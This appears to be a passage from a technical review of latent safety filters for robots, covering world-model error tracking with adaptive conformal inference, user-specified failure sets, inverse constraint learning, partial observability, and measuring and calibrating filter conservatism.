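Networks that learn from the same data can agree and all be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement hardly changed, so UNISafe treated the situation as familiar until the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's filter measures the world model's errors directly:

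1. After each action, it encodes the new camera image and measures how far the result is from the latent state that the model predicted.
2. It uses these errors to set a radius around the next prediction.
3. It searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest V, and judges the proposed action by that value.

When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors jumped, the radius grew and the filter steered away in time.

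The radius is set by *adaptive conformal inference*. With the paper's settings, the target is for 20% of errors to exceed the radius. Each error that exceeds it lowers the current tolerance by four percentage points, which tends to widen the next radius. Each error within it raises the tolerance by one point, so the changes cancel out when one error in five exceeds the radius. A cap on the radius keeps the search close to the prediction, since latent states further away may not correspond to anything real. The filter starts at the cap because it has no earlier errors to use.

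In a simulated test, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers delayed the images or altered the model's timing, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but the arm often stalled because UNISafe kept classifying its situation as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate.

They also made 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. In each run, the arm replayed recorded movements while one of four filters monitored it. When camera images were delayed by 10 frames, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the next best filter. UNISafe had less opportunity to stall in these replays than in the simulation.

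The filter can widen the radius beyond what recent predictions justify only after there is evidence of an error, which may be too late. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often errors exceed the radius, but not on how often the robot fails.

### Changing the failure set at run time

These filters all fix the failure set during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose it after training by supplying an image of what must not happen. For example, a user might need a robot sweeping chocolates across a table to keep them out of one corner today and collect them there tomorrow.

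AnySafe treats a state as a failure if it is similar enough to the picture. Comparing the world model's latent states directly worked poorly because the similarities did not match what people would consider close to failure. The researchers therefore trained another network to convert latent states into a form that reflects the positions of the relevant objects. In a driving simulation, this raised the average of the filter's accuracies on safe and unsafe states from 76% to 94%. A filter trained for one fixed region reached 97%.

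During training, AnySafe picks random images from its data and treats each in turn as the failure to avoid, so one filter can learn V for many possible failure sets.

A similarity threshold determines the size of the failure set. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated it with pairs of images, labeling a pair as similar if the car's positions were within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m of each other. The car's closest approach to the forbidden position then averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively. None of these changes required retraining the filter.

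On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 30 sweeps towards forbidden regions, and AnySafe almost always kept the objects at the required distance. They also tested three ordinary filters, each for a different region. AnySafe detected a new forbidden region between two of those regions, but none of the ordinary filters did.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that the picture shows something from the world model's training data, so a user could not ban a new kind of accident this way. AnySafe also needs many labels for object positions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explores filters that accept the constraint as a written instruction instead of a picture.

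### Inferring a ban from careful behaviour

A robot can also learn what to avoid through *inverse constraint learning*, which uses observations of an expert avoiding failure and needs no examples of failure. Qadri and colleagues showed that this method recovers the states from which failure is unavoidable instead of the failure set itself.

The proof compares the expert with a simulated learner that optimizes the same reward but has no forbidden states. If the learner sometimes enters a state that the expert never enters, the method marks that state as forbidden. The expert never enters a doomed state, so the method bans them all. The proof assumes that the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally. If the drivers in the data never used a safe side road, the method could ban that road too.

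Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. The learned excluded regions resembled the regions, calculated separately, where a collision was unavoidable, and were larger for the less agile car. For the agile car, the region of unavoidable collision was only slightly bigger than the obstacle. Earlier studies often used agile systems, which may be why the sets they learned looked like the failure set.

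A ban learned from a car with poor brakes can be too restrictive for a car with good ones. If the expert's car needs 80 m to stop and another car needs only 40 m from the same speed, the ban excludes 40 m of road that the other car could use.

If the expert's car has better brakes than the other car, the ban misses some states in which the other car can no longer avoid failure. A planner can still keep the other car safe if it looks ahead based on how that car brakes. The car has to start braking at 80 m to stay out of the ban, which starts at 40 m. Any route that keeps this car safe for good also avoids the smaller set of states in which the expert's car can't avoid failure, so the planner need not be overcautious, although Qadri and colleagues expect it to be unless the expert's car is extremely agile.

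One proposal is to infer a set of banned states from each of several robots and keep only the states that all the sets share. The result should be closer to the true failure set, and each new robot could use it to work out the states from which it cannot avoid failure.

### Failures that the camera cannot show

Even with plenty of data, a camera may not record the information needed to recognize a failure. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it always lifted the pan.

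A third version was also trained to predict infrared images, but used only the ordinary camera when it ran. It also lifted the pan every time, but usually earlier than necessary. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, but still could not determine how hot the wax was.

In another test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can show a spill once it happens but not whether the bottle is full. The researchers tested one filter that used only a camera and another that also used a touch sensor, and calibrated both to let through about 12% of the movements that would cause a spill. When the bottle was full, the robot spilled rice in 14% of 50 trials with each filter. Because it had less information, the camera-only filter blocked many more harmless pours at the same spill rate. When the bottle was empty, it allowed 18% of pours, while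 the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60%.

An encoder can also discard information that the camera does capture. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that the resulting failure may be impossible to detect from latent states and actions. For example, an encoder might keep the water level in a tank but drop the pressure, which has no effect on the level. The world model could then predict the level perfectly while the pressure rises until the tank bursts, and Cao and Bansal's filter would have no errors to react to. A fixed safety margin could be enough if the pressure always settled back to a normal range, but if it can rise without limit, the encoder has to change.

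### The minimum share of safe actions a filter must refuse

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a way to measure how overcautious an encoder forces a filter to be. The method sorts recorded actions, each labeled safe or unsafe according to what happened next, into *cells* of similar latent states and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action.

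Suppose two encoders sort the same 100 safe and 10 unsafe actions as follows:

| Cell | Encoder 1: safe | Encoder 1: unsafe | Encoder 2: safe | Encoder 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 9 | 15 | 10 |

A filter that gives one answer per cell and accepts no unsafe actions must refuse every cell that contains an unsafe action, but it can accept all the others. With encoder 1, it must refuse B and C, which contain 50 safe actions, and can accept A. The minimum share of safe actions it must refuse is therefore 50 out of 100, which is the overlap. This minimum equals the overlap for any number of cells. With encoder 2, it is 15%.

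The overlap depends on cell size. If every cell held a single action, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so the overlap is useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution. Most real filters can accept some actions in a cell and reject others, which lets them reject fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

A filter can also refuse fewer safe actions if it is allowed to miss a few unsafe ones. With encoder 1, a filter that accepted cell B would miss one unsafe action in 10 but refuse 20 safe actions instead of 50.

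### Calibrating a filter to miss at most 2%

Mootz and colleagues used conformal calibration to limit how many unsafe actions a filter misses. They trained a classifier to give each action a danger score, and the filter rejects actions that score at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, they took one unsafe action from each of 598 recorded episodes not used in training and chose the 11th-lowest danger score.

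A new unsafe action from the same source has at most an 11/599 (1.8%) chance of scoring below the threshold, by the same ranking argument as for Qian and colleagues' permitted gap. This holds even if the classifier is useless, but the threshold will then be so low that the filter refuses nearly everything.

The test was a simulated maze in which a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. A block sat in a random place, visible to the camera. When a filter refused a push, the ball braked. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs: a filter that uses the planner's own world model, one whose world model also learned from safety labels, and one with a separate encoder that learned only from those labels. They calibrated all three to miss at most 2% of unsafe actions:

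| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions. The other two filters led to even fewer wall collisions, but they often left the ball stuck. In episodes with a reachable goal, the ball reached neither a goal nor an obstacle 61% and 68% of the time with these filters, compared with 22% with the separate encoder.

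The researchers also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter that used the planner's world model produced the same result for both scenes in every pair, because the encoder had left the block out of its representation. This filter's overall miss rate met the 2% limit, but it accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. The filter with the separate encoder accepted 3% of them, a difference that the overall miss rate does not show.

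The 2% limit applies to actions like the random ones in the calibration data, so it does not strictly cover the runs in which the planner selected actions to reach goals. In those runs, the separate encoder also used a different classifier, which rejected 19% of safe actions instead of 16%.

The refusals depend on the classifier as well as the encoder. When the researchers gave the same type of classifier the exact positions of the ball and the block, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. All the results come from one maze and one world model, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet run the comparison on a physical robot.
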